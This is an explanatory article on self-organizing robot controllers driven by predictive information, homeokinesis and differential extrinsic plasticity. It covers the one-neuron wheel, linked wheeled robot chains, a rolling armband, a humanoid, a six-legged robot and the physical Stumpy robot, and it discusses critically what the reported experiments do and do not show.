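The wheel can move forward or backward at the same h, depending on the system's history. Physicists call this hysteresis, and Martius and colleagues call the cycle a self-induced hysteresis oscillation. The noise strength canceled out of the two-step TiPI, so the cycle continues even when the system is completely deterministic. Someone watching the wheel would see it run forward, slow down, turn back and later turn again, as if it were patrolling, although the equations don't specify where or when to turn.

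When C can also change, it rises until the oscillation begins and then fluctuates around an average of about 1.2. The valleys are deeper at that value, and h has to reach about ±0.056 before one of them disappears.

### What a long window would do

If PI were calculated over a very long window, the oscillation would stop. Noise occasionally pushes the ball over the hump, but the average wait between crossings grows exponentially with the depth of the valley and can far exceed the time a robot has for any behavior. If the window is much longer than that wait, the distribution of readings covers both valleys, and PI is highest when they are equally deep. The gradient then brings h to zero and keeps it there.

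The feedback strength C also settles. Martius and colleagues report that in earlier work, with h held at zero, maximizing PI brought C to slightly above 1, which they call the effective bifurcation point. In the noise-free equations, the single valley splits in two at exactly C = 1. With noise, C must be a little larger before the valleys are deep enough to hold the ball for a while. At the effective bifurcation point, the wheel can keep going in either direction, but a push can still reverse it. Chen and Prokopenko caution that maximizing an information measure does not always bring a system so close to a critical point.

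The long and short windows give different results because they measure different information. Over a long run, a forward reading predicts that the next will also be forward, which contributes up to one bit if the wheel spends equal time in each direction. A short window that starts from a known forward reading contains almost no uncertainty about direction, so that bit disappears. The remaining information comes from how small disturbances develop within the current valley. Following the gradient increases their effect by making the valley shallower until it disappears.

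### The same path as homeokinesis, at a different speed

Before Martius and colleagues derived the cycle from TiPI, Der and Martius (2011), in *From Fixed-Point Flows to Hysteresis Oscillators*, had studied the one-dimensional loop under homeokinesis, to find out which effects do not depend on a particular body. The time-loop error for one sensor and motor is ξ²/L². With ξ treated as given, the changes that reduce it are

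ΔC = ε(4ξ²/L²)(1/(2C) − s a)

Δh = −ε(4ξ²/L²) a

Apart from the factor in front, these are the TiPI updates. At any moment, C and h therefore change in the same directions under both rules. (In the version Der and Liebscher printed in 2002, the change in h is half as large as their error function gives.)

The factor still affects how a robot behaves. In homeokinesis it contains the squared prediction error, so a stalled wheel reverses quickly. It also becomes very large when the loop is insensitive. The TiPI factor γ depends only on L and never exceeds 2. It shrinks toward zero when the neuron is near its limit, so a saturated neuron recovers slowly. A sudden surprise does not by itself speed up the change, at least when γ has its average value.

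### Approximations

The updates for C and h rely on several approximations to the PI that Bialek and colleagues defined. Martius and colleagues replace the full PI with one-step PI and use only the two-step window in their robots. The remaining approximations concern the errors and the gradient.

The formula for the deviations assumes that the errors are small, and the entropies assume that they are Gaussian. The two-step result also requires the errors to be independent from one step to the next. A collision breaks all of these conditions. If a wheel running at half speed stalls, the error is about 0.5, and it keeps the same sign for as long as the wheel pushes against the obstacle. To avoid the Gaussian assumption, Martius and colleagues suggest treating the covariance formula as a new objective that measures variability by covariances instead of entropies. This objective is well defined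 for any robot, but it is no longer strictly an amount of information.

The rule makes a further approximation by using only the robot's one actual run, whereas the exact gradient averages over many imagined runs of the same window. Martius and colleagues call this a one-shot gradient. With a very small update rate, the individual errors would average out over time. But the rates in their experiments are finite and often large, and the researchers describe the result as only a rough approximation to the original TiPI.

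In the one-neuron system, the direction of a one-shot step depends on the product of the two deviations, δ₁δ₂. C and h move up the TiPI gradient if the deviations have the same sign and down it if the signs differ. With independent Gaussian errors and L at 0.82, the signs differ about 28 percent of the time, and in those cases the step would lower TiPI, which the rule is meant to raise.

### Where the predictability comes from

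The most consequential simplification is that Martius and colleagues leave ½ ln |D|, the entropy of the prediction errors, out of the gradient. This term is the part of TiPI that penalizes unpredictable behavior. They omit it because they assume the errors are essentially noise and do not depend on the controller.

If the noise variance is the same at every step, the update loses nothing by treating it as constant, because with one sensor it cancels out. But noise can change with behavior, for instance when a wheel goes from rolling smoothly to skidding. Suppose L is 1 and a change in the controller makes the second step's error variance four times the first's. The exact two-step predictive information falls from 0.35 to 0.11 nats, because the added noise makes the second step harder to predict from the earlier deviation. The update has no term for this loss. It responds to the loop's sensitivity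 and would make the same change whether or not the noise grew.

The controller's update therefore amplifies fluctuations and does nothing directly to keep them predictable. Martius and colleagues describe the rule's main effect as increasing the instability of the system. They expect predictability to come from the controller's simple structure. A one-layer controller turns similar readings into similar commands, and in their experience such simple controllers produce behavior with little noise. The fast-learning forward model also keeps the errors small, but by fitting itself to the behavior rather than by steering the robot toward behavior that is easy to predict.

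This link to prediction is weaker than the one in homeokinesis, because a homeokinetic robot changes its controller faster when its predictions fail. PI's two-sided definition is therefore not enough to explain why a TiPI robot moves in an orderly way. The limits of the motors, the simplicity of the controller and the body's own regularities are also part of the explanation.

### Climbing without arriving

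The one-neuron system "maximizes" predictive information only in the sense that it moves up the TiPI gradient on average. It never settles at a maximum. With C fixed at 1.1, TiPI is highest when the command is zero, but the wheel passes through that point quickly because rest is unstable. TiPI drops each time the wheel settles into its new direction, and it stays below its peak for most of the cycle. If C is free and something holds the wheel at rest, TiPI has no maximum, because ½ ln(1 + C²) grows without limit. In the running system, C stays near 1.2 because the wheel moves away from rest, where strong feedback would raise TiPI.

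The objective determines the direction of each change, apart from errors in the one-shot gradient. But where the system goes depends on how the wheel and controller move together, so one would not predict the oscillation from the objective alone.

*Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots* (2015) reports smooth, coordinated movement in six-legged and humanoid robots whose controllers follow TiPI. It also reports that maximizing PI leads to highly complex behavior of maximal dimension, in which movement varies in as many independent ways as the system allows, so increasing PI does not simply make movement smoother and more coordinated. The derivation does not guarantee that a simplified TiPI controller makes behavior more complex as it runs, and the paper treats this as a hypothesis to test.

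Martius and colleagues want a robot that keeps developing new behavior, so they do not regard the failure to settle as a defect. A robot that reached its maximum would stop developing. When C and h change about as fast as the body moves, each change alters the landscape in which the next one takes place. A stable behavior becomes unstable and disappears, leaving the robot in a different landscape with a different gradient. Der had already described this fast change as an essential part of homeokinetic robots' behavior, and the jointed armband does not travel without it. Martius and colleagues also cite Markovic and Gros, who found that with a related rule in networks of neurons, any finite update rate destroyed every stable state, leaving bursts of activity and chaos.

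For the same reason, Martius and colleagues call the process exploration dynamics rather than learning. Adjusting parameters to raise an objective is usually called learning, but they say that "actually nothing is learnt", because the system never reaches a final behavior that could count as the goal. Their usage is narrower than the everyday one. The forward model does learn in the ordinary sense of reducing its errors, and C and h reflect what has happened to the robot. But the controller does not get better at anything, and the wheel's reversals do not improve with repetition.

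The term also marks a difference from reinforcement learning, where an agent commonly explores by adding random numbers to its actions and reduces the randomness as it improves. In the TiPI robot, recent sensor readings and the current values of C and h fully determine the next change. Martius and colleagues argue that this keeps the search within movements the body can make, and that an agent that depends on a random number generator is not properly autonomous. They acknowledge that the search may become too narrow. They did not see this in active movement, where the growing instability keeps producing something new, but they think it may happen when a robot needs stabilizing behavior.

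## A chain of wheeled robots: coordination without communication

In the one-neuron system, only the wheel's own motor, friction and noise affected its speed. When several wheeled robots are joined, each wheel's speed also depends on the other wheels. Der, Güttler and Ay (2008), in *Predictive information and emergent cooperativity in a chain of mobile robots*, studied five two-wheeled robots in a row. Passive joints linked the robots' bodies, with no connection between their controllers. The only sensors measured wheel speed, so no robot could directly sense collisions or the forces in the joints.

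Each robot's controller had one neuron per wheel:

a₁ = tanh(C₁₁ s₁ + C₁₂ s₂)

a₂ = tanh(C₂₁ s₁ + C₂₂ s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the measured speeds of the robot's two wheels, and a₁ and a₂ are the target speeds for the next step. All five robots had the same weights. The researchers chose these weights themselves, ran a series of trials with each choice, and afterwards calculated the one-step predictive information (PI) from the recorded wheel speeds. The same group's *Videos* page (Research Network for Self-Organization of Robot Behavior) shows three of these weight settings in an arena without obstacles.

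| Weight from a wheel to itself | Weight from the other wheel | Behavior of the chain | PI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | Weak, incoherent fluctuations | Low |
| 1.0 | 0.07 | Wide range of speeds, still fairly predictable | High |
| 1.4 | 0 | Very active, but speeds only switch between extremes | Low |

The analysis of a single wheel helps explain this pattern. With a weight of 0.8, motion dies away. With a weight of 1.4, a wheel on its own would settle at about 81 percent of top speed, where the loop's sensitivity L is about 0.47. A push from a neighboring robot would then lose about half its effect at every step, and the wheel would soon return to its earlier speed. Near 1.0, close to the effective bifurcation point, a push on a slow wheel persists for many steps, which gives the wheels time to coordinate.

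The high-PI setting also has a small weight between each robot's two wheels, which the other two settings lack. At low speeds, this weight multiplies the robot's speed by 1.07 at each step when its wheels turn together, and by 0.93 when they turn in opposite directions, so driving straight builds up and spinning on the spot dies away. Part of the chain's success at this setting may come from this bias, so the three recordings do not isolate the effect of feedback strength.

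Martius and colleagues also point out that the PI of a single wheel sensor was highest when the robots cooperated well enough for the whole chain to navigate. The PI measured at one wheel therefore contained information about the coordination of all ten. However, no robot in this experiment was increasing its PI. The researchers varied the weights and found that high PI and coordinated travel occurred together.

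In *Predictive information and explorative behavior of autonomous robots*, Ay, Bertschinger and Der (2008) then derived a learning rule that raises PI and tried it on a single robot among cubic obstacles. Their rule assumed that the next reading is a fixed function of the present one plus Gaussian noise. According to Zahedi and colleagues, this assumption makes the rule equivalent to homeokinesis. They wanted a rule without the assumption, and they tested theirs on chains of wheeled robots.

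### Learning with tables

Zahedi and colleagues modeled their simulated robots on the Khepera. Each robot was 10 centimeters across, and the hinges could bend about 50 degrees to either side. The arena was an empty square, 8 meters on a side. As before, the only sensor reading was wheel speed, and the command was a desired wheel speed. The researchers sorted both speeds into four bins: fast backward, slow backward, slow forward and fast forward.

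With so few values, a controller can be a table instead of a neural network. The table, called a policy, gives the probability α(a | s) of each command a after each reading s. At the start, all commands are equally likely. To compute one-step PI, the robot also needs the forward model, δ(s′ | s, a), and the frequency of each reading, p(s), and it estimates both by counting.

From these tables, the rule gives every command a score:

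F(s, a) = p(s) Σ δ(s′ | s, a) log₂ [p(s′ | s) / p(s′)]

where the sum runs over all possible next readings. The score is high if the command tends to produce readings that are likely after the present one but less common overall. The numerator inside the logarithm rewards predictability, and the denominator rewards variety. The simplified rule for time-local predictive information (TiPI) leaves out the penalty for unpredictable behavior, whereas here it acts directly on the controller.

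The policy then changes by

Δα(a | s) = α(a | s) [F(s, a) − average F] / (n + 1)

where n is the number of steps so far and the average is over the commands the policy might issue after s. Commands that score above average become more likely. Zahedi and colleagues derive this update from the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes a probability distribution. Raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.02 therefore counts as a bigger step than raising one from 0.50 to 0.51. The resulting equations have the same form as those in evolutionary game theory for strategies that spread when they do better than average.

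The rule relies on one-step PI and ignores that a new policy also changes how often each reading occurs. Unlike the TiPI rule, it slows down over time because each step is divided by n + 1. The controllers therefore settle and can reasonably be said to learn. The rule follows the gradient of PI directly instead of treating PI as a reward, so it is not reinforcement learning.

### One controller per robot or one per wheel

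Zahedi and colleagues compared two ways of dividing control. In the "combined" version, each robot has one controller that reads both wheel speeds and commands both wheels. With 16 possible pairs of speeds and 16 pairs of commands, its policy is a table of 256 entries. In the "split" version, each wheel has its own controller with a table of 16 entries, and the controllers cannot exchange signals, even within one robot.

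Zahedi and colleagues report on chains of one, three and five robots; they also tried two and four, which added nothing new. Each run lasted a million steps at ten steps per second, or nearly 28 simulated hours. PI rose in all six set-ups. Because a combined controller handles two sensors and a split controller only one, their PI values are not directly comparable. The team therefore also calculated the PI of each robot's pair of wheels from the last 500,000 steps of the recordings, this time with 30 bins per wheel.

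| Robots | One controller for each | PI computed by the controller (bits) | PI per robot, from recordings (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot | 1.66 of a possible 4 | 2.60 |
| 1 | Wheel | 1.80 of a possible 2 | 4.01 |
| 3 | Robot | 0.90 of a possible 4 | 1.59 |
| 3 | Wheel | 0.80 of a possible 2 | 2.25 |
| 5 | Robot | 0.89 of a possible 4 | 1.70 |
| 5 | Wheel | 0.84 of a possible 2 | 2.39 |

In the recordings, separate wheel controllers gave higher PI at every length. The table does not report the spread across repeated runs, so the small difference between three and five robots does not mean much.

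To compare behavior, Zahedi and colleagues divided the arena into 400 squares and counted how often the middle robot was in each one. The entropy of these counts, called coverage entropy, is high when the robot spreads its time evenly over the arena. They calculated it for the whole run and for a short moving window, where a high value means the robot is traveling instead of jittering in place. They used the moving-window value as an indirect measure of coordination, because a chain travels only if most of its robots push the same way.

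Every set-up eventually covered the whole arena. The five-robot chain with ten wheel controllers became a good explorer soonest, followed by the three-robot chain with six. A single robot with two wheel controllers took much longer to explore comparably well. All the set-ups with combined controllers did worse than those with split ones.

This surprised the researchers because a longer chain disturbs each wheel more, and no controller measures what the other robots do. A wheel controller also receives less information than a robot controller, so it should cope worse with the disturbances.

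### How the joints coordinate the wheels

The learned policies of the single robot with two wheel controllers show how a wheel gets a high PI. When a wheel is running fast, its controller commands a slower speed or even the opposite direction. Because the wheel has inertia, within a tenth of a second it only slows down and keeps turning in the same direction. The controller then commands "fast" again with probability 0.95. The wheel therefore alternates between fast and slow while the robot drives straight ahead. In the other 5 percent of cases, the wheel changes direction and the robot turns or backs up.

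A rough calculation shows why this pattern has such a high PI. If all four readings are equally common, the entropy of the next reading is 2 bits. After a fast reading, the next is certain to be slow. After a slow reading, the two main possibilities have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, leaving 0.29 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is therefore 0.14 bits. Subtracting this from 2 bits gives a PI of about 1.86 bits, close to the 1.80 in the table. Much of this PI comes from the rapid alternation between two speeds, which doesn't help the robot travel.

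In a chain, the joints transmit the inertia and pushes of the other robots to each wheel. Suppose most wheels are driving forward and one controller commands its wheel to go backward. The rest of the chain drags the wheel forward, so its next reading is "forward" despite the command. The controller has no information about what caused this speed, but it bases its next command on that reading. If its policy favors keeping the present direction, the wheel soon drives forward with the others and adds to the forward force on any other wheel that tries to go backward.

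Moving together also helps both parts of PI. When the robots push against one another, the forces largely cancel, and the wheels stay within a narrow range of speeds. Any larger movement depends on what the other controllers do next, which is hard to predict from a wheel's own reading. When the robots push the same way, the wheels can reach high speeds, and the chain's momentum makes the next reading easier to predict. The chain still has to reverse sometimes, because a wheel that only ran forward would produce only half of its possible readings.

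In the three-robot chain with six wheel controllers, a fast-running wheel is commanded to keep its direction about 60 percent of the time. A single wheel with this policy would reverse often, but Zahedi and colleagues reason that the chain changes direction only if at least two robots, and so four wheels, switch at once. They estimate the probability of this at about 0.4⁴, or 2.6 percent per step. With five robots, six wheels must switch, which gives 0.4⁶, or 0.4 percent. At ten steps per second, the average wait for a reversal would be about 4 seconds in the shorter chain and 24 seconds in the longer one. These figures are rough because they treat the wheels' choices as independent. They still show how a longer chain, whose advantage is mostly mechanical, can travel further with almost the same policy in each wheel.

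### Why the smaller controllers did better

The mechanical argument explains the effect of length, but not why a controller for each wheel did better than one for each robot. A combined controller can do everything two split controllers can, since it could ignore each wheel when commanding the other. So its lower PI must come from how it learns.

Zahedi and colleagues first checked whether learning had slowed too early. Other learning-rate schedules, including a constant one, made no difference. They then built a combined controller for a single robot by multiplying the probabilities in its two learned wheel policies, and let it learn for another million steps. The policy hardly changed, with a distance of about two millionths between the old and new tables. The robot behaved as it had with separate controllers, and the controller's PI was twice that of a single wheel controller, as expected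 for two wheels. The combined controller could therefore hold the better solution but had failed to find it from a uniform start.

Zahedi and colleagues offer a geometric explanation in which each possible policy is a point in a space. Because the probabilities in each row must add up to 1, a combined policy has 240 free numbers and a pair of wheel policies has only 24, so the split policies form a thin surface inside the much larger space. Gradient ascent climbs from the starting point and can stop at a minor peak, where every small change lowers PI. They propose that the large space has a great many minor peaks with mediocre PI, and that the surface of split policies misses most of them but still contains very high peaks.

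The experiment with the combined controller supports this idea for a single robot, though Zahedi and colleagues say they have not verified the geometry analytically. They did not repeat the experiment with three or five robots, where a combined controller would also have to deal with pushes from neighboring robots. The results are therefore too limited to conclude that less communication is better in general. Martius and colleagues later used separate controllers again, with 18 in the armband.

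### Does the chain try to explore?

The learning rule includes no goal of exploring, although the five-robot chain may look as if it is trying to explore when it crosses the arena, backs away from a wall and sets off again. The rule's three tables hold only wheel speeds and commands, with no record of places visited. The researchers calculated the coverage entropy from the simulator's view of the arena and never fed it back to the robots. A controller's command probabilities don't depend on whether the chain has crossed a square before.

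The results are also evidence against the idea that higher PI makes a robot explore more. The single robot with wheel controllers had a PI of 4.01 bits, against 2.39 per robot in the five-robot chain, yet it took much longer to cover the arena. Higher PI did go with better coverage when only the type of controller changed, not the number of robots. Zahedi and colleagues warn that a rise in PI is not enough to predict how behavior will change, because the change depends on the body.

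Zahedi and colleagues tried between 3 and 30 bins for the wheel speeds and chose four after finding that the robots coordinated less well with more than eight bins than with four. The chain is still task-free, since no term in the rule refers to coordination, but its performance partly reflects this choice.

Linked robots can coordinate their movement in different ways. Baldassarre, Trianni and Bonani (2007), in *Self-Organised Coordinated Motion in Groups of Physically Connected Robots*, also gave each robot a simple neural controller with only local sensor readings, but they produced that controller by artificial evolution. Harvard's engineering school describes "link-bots", V-shaped chains of 3D-printed particles with tilted legs, which move in a coordinated way on a vibrating surface without any controller.

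## The armband and the humanoid: whole-body behavior from the time-local rule

The armband that Martius and colleagues simulated in 2013 is a flexible ring of six rigid segments with 12 hinges and 6 sliding joints. It has no wheels, so it can travel only if these joints move in a suitable order, whereas a chain of wheeled robots travels as soon as most of its wheels turn the same way.

The researchers deliberately made this harder by giving the armband weak motors. With strong motors, a command of zero moves every joint to its center position, so the ring becomes nearly circular and the slightest push sets it rolling. The armband's motors are too weak to hold that shape, so gravity and the ground deform the ring, and a joint's actual position can be far from its target.

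Each of the armband's 18 joints has its own neuron, which reads only that joint's angle or length and sets only that joint's target. The neurons exchange no signals, so the rest of the armband can affect a neuron only by moving its joint. The armband is in effect 18 copies of the one-neuron system joined by a body. Martius and colleagues gave each neuron that system's averaged updates for C and h, which avoid the one-shot gradient's steps in the wrong direction.

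### Rolling depends on the update rate

Martius and colleagues first held C fixed and h at zero. No value of C made the armband travel far, whereas the wheeled chain had traveled well with fixed weights near 1.0.

Martius and colleagues then let the rule change the thresholds and measured how far the armband travelled on an empty plane in 10 simulated minutes, with 10 runs for each update rate ε. At the reported 25 updates per second, each run contained 15,000 updates. The armband began to travel only when ε passed a certain value, and it kept rolling at a wide range of higher values. This is the best-supported result of the armband study because it rests on repeated runs and a measured distance.

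The one-neuron system suggests why the rate matters. With h fixed at zero and C above 1, a neuron settles into one of its two valleys and holds its joint to one side. If all 18 neurons do this, the ring is stuck in one shape. A changing h eventually makes every joint switch sides. If h changes slowly, the ring has probably come to rest before the next joint switches. With a faster change, one joint can switch while the ring is still moving from the previous switch, so the joints may start to move in coordination.

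The researchers also set ε to zero while the armband was rolling, and it stopped. It started again when they restored ε a few seconds later. The frozen weights and thresholds had worked a moment earlier, so they do not contain a complete program for rolling. The thresholds also have to keep changing. Martius and colleagues say that this fast change takes the place of a recurrent network, in which neurons feed signals back to one another and so carry activity from step to step.

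They report a similar benefit for the wheeled chain, which cooperated and explored better when its thresholds could oscillate, because the oscillation helped it get out of dead ends. They give no figures for this.

### How the armband turns back at a wall

In a 40-second recording, the armband rolled left, hit a wall and rolled back to the right. It then climbed over an obstacle, hit the opposite wall and reversed again. No sensor detected the walls or the obstacle. Martius and colleagues attribute the initial choice of left or right to spontaneous symmetry breaking.

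They do not trace the reversal joint by joint, but the one-neuron cycle may explain it. As the ring rolls, each segment moves down the front, along the ground and up the back, and the ring's weight bends the joints differently at each place. A neuron with a positive C responds to a bend by commanding more of the same bend. Meanwhile, h moves against the command, so the joint becomes easier to bend the other way. The neurons therefore amplify the bending that rolling already causes, in the order the segments reach the ground. Rolling the other way takes the same bends in the opposite order.

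When a wall blocks the front of the ring, the joints there stop short of their targets and the wave of bending breaks up. If the thresholds were fixed, the ring could rest against the wall. But each neuron's threshold h keeps moving against its command, so every joint pressing toward the wall gradually loses its drive and reverses. Some of these reversals push the ring away from the wall. Nothing blocks it in that direction, so the bends can follow one another around the ring again, now in the opposite order.

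Martius and colleagues argue that the armband does not merely bounce, because it reverses in particular when its motors are weak and the ring is badly deformed. Freezing the controller at the moment of impact would not show whether they are right, because the frozen armband stops rolling even without a wall. They show the reversal in one plotted run and the matching video, but do not report how often the armband reversed, got stuck or climbed over an obstacle.

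A collision can also reverse a robot that has two ready-made patterns of movement. *Self-organized attractoring in locomoting animals and robots* (2024) describes a wheeled Lego robot with equivalent forward and backward patterns. Contact with its surroundings can switch it from one to the other. The armband's two rolling directions are equivalent in the same way, but neither continues unless the thresholds keep changing.

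The update rate in the recording is uncertain because Martius and colleagues give 0.5 in the paper but 0.005 on the page with the video. For a single neuron with C at 1.2, h would take about 57 steps, or a little over two seconds, to move from one switching point to the other at a rate of 0.005, and less than one step at 0.5. The armband may roll at both rates, but its thresholds would behave very differently.

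### An armband that evolved to roll

Rempis (2012), in *Evolving complex neuro-controllers with interactively constrained neuro-evolution*, used artificial evolution on the same robot. According to Martius and colleagues, this produced recurrent networks that rolled the armband in a given direction. A fitness function written for the task scored each network, and the networks took many generations to perform well.

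With the rule for time-local predictive information (TiPI) and one neuron per joint, the armband started rolling without any such search. Martius and colleagues report that it also responds to its surroundings, sometimes switches from rolling to jumping, and keeps working under very different physical conditions.

The evolved armband rolls in the direction the experimenter chose, while the TiPI armband's direction depends on chance and on what it runs into. Martius and colleagues do not compare the speeds of the two or say how the evolved networks behave at a wall. Their comparison shows that an armband can roll without being selected for rolling, but not that the TiPI rule makes it roll better.

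### One controller for the humanoid

The humanoid has 17 motorized joints and a single controller that connects every joint's sensor to every joint's motor, using 289 weights and 17 thresholds. The robot's only sensors measure joint angles, so the controller gets no direct information about balance, height or contact with the ground.

Martius and colleagues placed it in four settings:

- on a flat floor
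- on a bungee-like spring attached to its upper body, whose anchor stayed at a fixed height but could move sideways
- at a high bar, with its hands attached but free to turn and slide
- in a narrow pit

In the videos, the robot on the floor starts with small weights and lies still. After some activity builds up, a smooth movement appears, repeats several times and fades, and another takes its place.

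To test whether the setting affected the controller as well as the movement, the researchers ran the robot for 40 simulated minutes in each setting from three starting poses. One pose was upright and the others leaned forward 0.5 and 5 degrees. The simulation had no added noise, so two runs from the same pose would have been identical. All 12 runs began with the same weights, which came from an earlier period on the bungee.

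The researchers sampled the weight matrix C once per second and calculated how much it differed between runs, averaged over time. They then used hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar runs first and then merges groups into a tree. The three runs from each setting grouped together, so the weights alone were enough to tell which runs shared a setting. The pit runs formed the most distinct group, followed by the high-bar runs. Martius and colleagues conclude that the robot had "internalized" its physical conditions, though the clustering shows only that the conditions consistently affected the weights.

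The floor and bungee groups were much closer to each other, even though their movements looked different in the videos. The method may have hidden part of the difference, because the researchers removed the signs of the weights before comparing the matrices. They did this because reversing certain signs can leave a rhythmic movement essentially unchanged. But to run, Der's suspended humanoid needed a negative weight from each joint to itself, and this comparison would treat that weight as equal to a positive one. The shared starting weights may also have kept the floor runs close to the bungee runs.

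Three runs per setting is a small sample, and the starting poses within each setting were almost the same. The grouping would be more convincing if the runs had also started with different weights.

### Counting independent movements

A robot with many joints may move in only a few independent ways. In a regular walk, many joints follow one shared rhythm, so a few numbers can describe the whole body. Martius and colleagues wanted to know whether the humanoid's movement was similarly simple. Standard methods for estimating a system's dimension worked poorly because the robot changed its behavior too often. A long recording contained so many different movements that the data looked high-dimensional even if each movement was simple.

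They therefore cut the recording into chunks of equal length and applied principal component analysis to each. The first component is the combination of joint angles that varies most, and each later component is the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation. The effective dimension of a chunk is the number of components needed to account for 95 percent of its variance. One component is enough to describe an elbow and a shoulder that always move in proportion, but two are needed if the elbow follows a quarter of a cycle later. They interpolated between whole numbers, so if three components covered 93 percent and four covered 97, the dimension would be 3.5.

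They repeated the calculation for many chunk lengths, using 40-minute runs on the bungee. In short chunks, the TiPI robot's movement had far fewer dimensions than its body has joints. The number of dimensions rose as the chunks got longer and began to include several different movements.

Some increase is likely with any robot, since a body can do more in a minute than in a second. The researchers included several controls:

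| Data | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random motor commands | Check that the measure recognizes unrelated signals | Maximal dimension |
| Joint angles produced by random commands | Show how much the body smooths the movement | Lower than for the commands themselves |
| Joint angles with ε = 0 | Show what a frozen controller produces | Less complex than with a changing controller |

A high dimension is not a sign of well-organized behavior, since the random commands, which are pure noise, have the highest. The TiPI robot's movement is distinctive because it is simple over short periods and varied over long ones. The key comparison for the variety is with the frozen controller, and it supports the view that changing the weights adds new movements. Martius and colleagues go further, saying that the changing controller produces more complex behavior than any fixed one, but their comparison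 can't establish this for fixed controllers they did not run. They also show how much the dimension varied between chunks, but not between repeated runs.

A further analysis compared the movements in different 10-second chunks, using the first six components of each. Chunks close together in time usually contained much the same movement. Similar movements also reappeared after longer gaps, so the robot does not just drift from one new behavior to the next.

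Martius and colleagues argue that the rule keeps the search within movements the body can make, and they take the humanoid's results as support. They see this as a promising way around the "curse of dimensionality", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a body gains joints. A body with 17 joints would have about 129 million poses even if each joint had only three positions. They suggest that a second level of learning could build useful skills from the movements the robot finds, or that TiPI could replace random exploration in reinforcement learning. They did not test either suggestion on the armband or the humanoid, so it is unknown whether the movements would help a robot learn a task faster.

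### Whether behavior becomes more complex

The component count can overstate the dimension of even simple movements. A regular walk is one-dimensional in the sense that a single number, the phase of the stride, determines the whole pose. But describing the walk usually takes several components because the joints reach their extremes at different times.

In *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots*, Martius and Olbrich used a measure that avoids this problem. It depends on how quickly the number of distinguishable states grows as the measurement gets finer. The movement has one dimension if halving the smallest visible difference doubles the number of states, and two if it quadruples the number.

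Researchers tested a simplified version of the TiPI rule on a simulated six-legged robot with 18 motorized joints. Its sensors measured the joint angles and the vertical speed of its trunk. Within eight minutes, the robot went from moving up and down to jumping with its whole body. They stopped the rule after two, four and eight minutes and recorded a million steps of each behavior, more than five hours of simulated time. They analyzed the signal from one hind-leg joint.

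| Time at which the rule stopped | Dimension at coarse resolution | Core complexity (nats) | Predictive information, estimated directly (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1.25 | 0.85 | about 9 |
| 4 minutes | 3.36 | 3.91 | about 5.5 |
| 8 minutes | 3.45 | 4.79 | about 4 |

Core complexity is the part of predictive information (PI) that remains after removing the effects of measurement resolution and the size of the movement. It rose sharply between two and four minutes. The later rise is less certain because the eight-minute value has a spread of about one nat.

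The direct estimate of PI fell throughout. Martius and Olbrich explain that this estimate reflects the finest resolution the data allow, and that the jumping was noisier at that scale. They consider core complexity more trustworthy and conclude that the behavior became more complex. This conclusion depends on the choice of measure and on a single example of each behavior.

Unlike the armband, the six-legged robot kept moving much as before when its controller stopped changing. One likely reason is that its controller connects all the joints, and such connections can sustain a rhythm with fixed weights, whereas the armband's neurons are separate. Not every robot that learns by this kind of rule therefore stops at ε = 0; stopping is a property of the armband and its controllers.

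### A physical robot

The armband, the humanoid and the six-legged robot existed only in simulation, where joint sensor signals can be much cleaner than on real hardware. *Self-exploration of the stumpy robot with predictive information maximization* (Martius, Jahn and colleagues, 2014) reports the first test of the algorithm on a physical robot, called Stumpy, which moves by swinging its upper part. Its sensors gave noisy signals with sudden peaks.

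Stumpy nevertheless developed several ways of moving. The videos from Martius, Jahn and colleagues show it traveling in straight lines and curves, turning on the spot and rocking from side to side. While rocking, it sometimes re-centered its upper part just before it would have tipped over. The researchers also put it in a wok weighted with books, where it rotated. When someone stopped it by hand, the rotation built up again.

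Stumpy also fell often, and people had to set it upright. In one video, it tips over and a researcher holds it in the air, where it does not move. The researchers included this to show that the movement depends on feedback from the surroundings, though they add that the robot might start moving again if the controller had time to adapt. The videos show that the rule can work with real motors and poor sensors, but they include no measurements comparable to the armband's distances or the humanoid's dimensions.

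## A synaptic rule with no stated objective: differential extrinsic plasticity

The rules behind Stumpy, the armband and the homeokinetic robots all start from a quantity to raise or lower, either time-local predictive information (TiPI) or the time-loop error. In 2015, Der and Martius started instead from the connections between neurons, with a rule they called differential extrinsic plasticity (DEP) and summed up as "chaining together what changes together". The controller is still a single layer of tanh neurons with no reward or target, but the robots move more regularly than the TiPI robots. A simulated humanoid crawls, a six-legged robot walks in recognizable gaits, and a robot with its hands on a crank turns the wheel.

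### From Hebb's rule to DEP

Under a plain Hebbian rule, the weight from sensor j to motor i grows with the product aᵢ sⱼ of the motor command and the sensor reading. This tends to hold the robot in one posture. If its elbow and shoulder are both bent, the sensors and motors of both joints are active, so the weights between them grow, and the stronger weights keep the joints bent. In a linear approximation, almost any posture can sustain itself this way.

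Differential Hebbian learning multiplies rates of change instead, so holding a posture no longer strengthens any weights. But one of the two factors is still the rate of change of the controller's own command. If the controller's weights are all zero, its commands never change, so it never learns, however hard someone pushes the robot.

DEP replaces the change in the command with a change worked out from what the sensors did next. Let v be the list of rates at which the sensor readings are changing, and v′ the same list a short time later. The inverse model M is a table that translates changes in readings back into the changes in commands that could have caused them. The rule is

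τ dC/dt = (M v′) vᵀ − C

In many of the robots, each motor has one sensor that measures what the motor controls, so M simply pairs them up. Each weight then follows

τ dCᵢⱼ/dt = v′ᵢ vⱼ − Cᵢⱼ

The weight from sensor j to motor i grows if a movement at j tends to precede a movement in the same direction at i. The rule is called extrinsic because the second movement counts whether the motor, a collision or someone's hand caused it. The last term makes old correlations fade over a time τ, which was between 0.4 and 4 seconds in the 2015 experiments, so C is a running average of recent correlations.

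The controller rescales these weights to a fixed overall size κ before using them, so only their pattern matters, and κ sets the strength of the feedback. All movement dies out if κ is small and becomes chaotic if κ is very large. Rescaling the whole table at once lets the most active joints dominate, while rescaling each motor's weights separately involves every joint in the movement. In some experiments the thresholds h also change, moving against the present command as they do under homeokinesis and TiPI.

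Der and Martius compared DEP with differential Hebbian learning on the six-legged robot. The Hebbian controller could not start by itself, so after ten seconds they gave it the weights that DEP had developed. It still failed to keep the robot moving, and a strong push at 45 seconds made little difference. The DEP robot responded to the same push with a new movement. The comparison uses only one run per rule, and Der and Martius note that Hebbian controllers with other starting weights can also keep the robot moving.

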